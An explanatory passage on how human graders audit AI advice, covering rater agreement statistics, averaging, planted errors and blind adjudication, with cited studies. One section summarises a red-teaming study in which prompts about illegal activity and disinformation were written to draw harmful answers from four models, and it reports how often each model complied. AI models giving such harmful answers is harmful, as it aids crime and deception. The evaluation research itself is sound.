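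Jafari and colleagues argue that the disagreement was principled. In interviews after the ratings, one psychiatrist (Expert A) said their first question was whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and Expert C about whether it would suit people from different cultures.

The best evidence for this comes from the boundaries scale. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. The two experts consistently applied different rules, and blinding them to more information would not have helped.

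It is less clear that the rest of the disagreement was principled. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so nobody knows how often they would have given a different rating a month later. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have found good reasons for scores they had given by instinct.

The paper also describes the harm scales in two opposite ways. Its methods section says that 5 was the best score on every scale, but its results section reports higher harm scores as more harm. Expert C's harm scores averaged 4.73 and 4.78, so the paper describes this psychiatrist as seeing the most danger. If 5 was the best score, Expert C saw the least. That seems more likely, because otherwise Expert C would have rated the typical answer almost as harmful as the scale allowed. Expert C could still have coherently judged the answers mostly harmless but badly lacking in disclaimers,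 though that would differ from the view the paper describes.

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to repeat it. The dispute about disclaimers is the most useful part for an audit because it is about what counts as an adequate warning. Auditors can't expect graders to agree on that by themselves.

### What averaging can and can't do

Researchers often deal with disagreement among graders by averaging their scores. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared how a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 and six senior diabetes clinicians answered questions about readings from continuous glucose monitors. The same clinicians then rated the answers without being told the source. Three clinicians rated each answer, and nobody rated their own.

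The ICC for overall quality was 0.272 for one clinician and 0.529 for the average of three. The Spearman-Brown formula links the two figures. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* similar graders is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.272 and *k* = 3, this gives 0.816 / 1.544 = 0.529. Reaching 0.8 would take about 11 clinicians per answer. Clinical accuracy, which matters most in an audit, had the lowest single-grader ICC (0.087) and would need about 42 clinicians.

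Those numbers may even be optimistic for an audit that compares chatbots. The clinicians gave the chatbot's answers an average of 4.37 out of 5 and the human answers 3.58, and agreement about that large difference raises the overall ICC. Among the chatbot's answers alone, the single-grader ICC was 0.154, which implies about 22 clinicians for a reliability of 0.8. (Among the human answers it was 0.045, though the study was too small to establish that the two figures really differed.)

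Guo and colleagues call their single-grader ICC of 0.272 "fair," while Jafari and colleagues call their 0.269 "poor." Because the labels differ for nearly identical values, the numbers are more useful than the labels.

The formula assumes that the extra graders resemble the existing ones and that their differences cancel out. Averaging helps when clinicians differ because some were tired or misread a chart. But when they differ like Experts A and C, a 2 and a 4 average to a 3 that neither psychiatrist would defend. The average of 11 such graders mostly measures how many of them hold each view.

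Averages can also hide the rare answers that auditors are looking for. Guo's clinicians raised a major safety concern in three of 432 ratings of the chatbot's answers and three of 432 ratings of the human answers. Suppose one of three clinicians spots a dangerous dose and scores it 2 on the safety scale, where 0 means no concern, and the other two score it 0. The average is 0.67, which is below a minor concern. The auditors should have someone look into the 2 before they average the scores.

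Even with moderate agreement, one grader can distort a comparison if graders don't all score the same material. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), by Li, Mo and colleagues, two of four specialists scored each simulated hearing consultation without knowing its source. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.57 for one specialist and 0.73 for the average of two. The AI system scored higher than the human audiologists in all 58 cases, and its lead was about twice as large in Chinese (1.75 points) as in English (0.91).

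However, the specialist who favoured the AI most had scored only Chinese consultations. Without that person's scores, the AI's lead in Chinese fell to about 1.3 points, which roughly halved the difference between the languages. Li and colleagues can't tell whether this specialist was unusually severe on the human audiologists or better at noticing problems in Chinese. The AI still led overall when any one specialist was excluded, so the problem affects the comparison between languages far more than the main result. In the invented audit, both graders read every answer from both advisers, which prevents this imbalance.

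### Higher agreement about harmful requests

Graders can agree well when the cases are clearer. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, collected 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, designed to get harmful answers from four models. Seventeen trained annotators, who didn't know which model had answered, rated 2,904 responses from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful." Their agreement, measured by alpha, was about 0.80, the usual standard for good agreement.

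Graders probably agreed more because many of these judgements were easier than deciding whether a warning fits a risk. For example, it is easy to tell an explanation of how to commit a crime from a refusal. The four models also varied widely, from about 11% harmful responses for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to about 62% for Pixtral 12B, and such differences make it easier for graders to agree.

Agreement was notably lower for Claude's responses. Van Doren and Ford think this was because Claude refused more often, rather than because the annotators disagreed about how harmful its answers were. The rarity of harmful responses may also have contributed, because a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply when almost every response gets the lowest rating. A single figure for the whole study would have hidden this variation. Auditors who find high agreement on Alder's answers can't assume they will find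 it on Birch's.

### Agreeing and being wrong

High agreement doesn't show that the graders are right. If both graders know only an outdated tax limit, they will both pass a wrong answer that uses it. Graders who both suspect Alder may also agree more than fair graders would, because both will flag its mildly worded warnings.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had 12 people with teaching experience rate videos for accuracy and other qualities. The narrator of a biology video said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy it before division begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. An AI system that the researchers were testing flagged the mistake. More graders with the same gap in their knowledge would have made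 the wrong verdict look better supported.

Graders who see the same hint can also make the same mistake. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Radiologists who adopted the same false suggestion would have agreed with each other because of the suggestion, even though it was wrong.

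In Dong's study, alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after the graders saw the AI system's scores and explanations. The graders' scores also moved closer to the researchers' reference scores, so seeing the AI's output may have helped. But the researcher who settled the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. With reference scores based only on the graders' original scores, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. The graders had also seen every video before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

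### Getting scores an auditor can trust

Scoring truth and confidence separately also shows what graders disagree about. In the invented audit, 16 answers got a flag from only one grader. If graders only tick "confident error", the auditors can't tell why. With separate scores, they might learn that the graders disagreed about the facts in three cases and about the warnings in 13. They could then check those three answers against the documented ones and write a clearer rule on warnings.

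If auditors assign the two judgements to different people, they can give each group its own instructions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes how AI models can score a sentence's confidence from 0 to 100 on its wording alone, without considering whether the claim is true. Human graders could follow the same instruction, and those who haven't looked up the correct answer will find it easier. For the judgement about truth, auditors could borrow from *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), which proposes checking what simulated people in social research did without reading their fluent explanations. A grader of advice could check a bare list of claims, such as "annual limit: £25,000", provided whoever compiles the list doesn't change their meaning.

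Confidence alone doesn't settle whether a warning fits the risk, so graders also need anchored examples, which are sample answers with the correct score attached. Suppose a user asks whether to double tonight's dose of a medicine after missing the morning one, and for this medicine that would be dangerous. The anchors could be:

- "Yes, take both. Always consult a professional for medical advice." This is a confident error, because the stock phrase doesn't tell the user that doubling the dose is risky.
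- "It's probably fine to take both." This is also a confident error. The word "probably" expresses some doubt but gives no reason to check first.
- "I think you can take both, but with some medicines that is dangerous. Ask a pharmacist before you do." This is wrong but carries a warning that fits the risk.

Jafari's psychiatrists also discussed anchors and practised together, but they still disagreed. General descriptions of each score are probably not enough, so the examples have to cover the cases graders are likely to dispute, such as whether a suggestion to see a doctor counts as a disclaimer. If the experts disagree with the rule itself, the auditors can report the error rate under both rules. Jafari and colleagues similarly recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and keeping their ratings separate.

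Graders should score independently before any discussion, and they shouldn't see an automated judge's scores either. Morabito and colleagues hid their AI judge's scores from the people who checked them. Graders can then correct oversights through discussion, but any agreement they reach afterwards may only reflect who was more persuasive.

#### Planted errors

Agreement statistics can't show how many errors the graders missed together. To measure that, auditors can add answers with known errors to the set being graded and count how many the graders catch.

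Dong and colleagues similarly replaced some of the AI system's scores with scores that were at least two points off, without telling the graders. The graders expressed disagreement with the false score 44% of the time across the 26 planted errors kept for analysis, and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of errors of two points and 55% of errors of four. This shows that graders can miss more than half of an AI's mistakes even after being told that it could be wrong. However, these were mistakes in scores for teaching videos, so the figures don't show how well graders would spot bad advice.

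The results would let an auditor correct the reported error rate. With *m* again standing for the share of real errors that graders miss and *f* for the share of acceptable answers they wrongly flag, the true rate is roughly

(reported rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

In the invented audit, each grader flagged 8% of the answers. If each catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of acceptable answers, the true error rate is (0.08 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.04), or about 5.3%.

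The correction can be no more accurate than the estimates it uses. If a grader catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. False alarms are harder to measure because they are rarer, so auditors need many answers that they know to be sound. The planted errors must also resemble the advisers' real ones, because an obvious error, such as advice to drink bleach, would test only whether graders are paying attention.

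Auditors could use planted errors to repeat Hosking's test on their own graders. They would write each false answer in two versions, one confident and one hesitant, and show each grader only one. If the graders spot 18 of 20 hesitant errors but only 12 of 20 confident ones, confident wording is making them miss errors. The auditors should write equal numbers of planted answers in Alder's and Birch's usual styles, and exclude them all from the final results.

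#### Blind adjudication

An adjudicator settles the graders' disagreements. In the invented audit, the adjudicator decides 16 of the 24 flagged answers and so could put the final error rate anywhere between 4% and 12%. An adjudicator who suspects Alder could distort the error rate more than either grader could.

The adjudicator should therefore not know which adviser gave the answer, which grader flagged it or what the hypothesis is. They should see the original answer, the documented correct answer and the scoring rules, and write down a verdict before reading the graders' reasons. They shouldn't see comments from an AI judge that the audit is also evaluating, because the reference scores would favour that judge, as they may have in Dong's study.

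Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can settle disagreements like those between their psychiatrists, because it assumes that there is a correct answer. This objection is good when the question is whether a chatbot has been empathetic enough, but much weaker for a verdict on the ISA limit, which anyone can look up. Warnings are somewhere in between, because an adjudicator can decide whether an answer meets the audit's written rule but can't prove that the rule is right.

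Adjudicators normally see only the disputed answers, so they miss mistakes that both graders made. They should also review the eight answers that both graders flagged and a random sample of the 176 that neither did, without knowing which are which. The sample has to be large, because if the adjudicator read 30 of the 176 and found no confident errors, the rest could still plausibly contain as many as 15. With only 200 answers, it would be safer to have someone with different training read them all.
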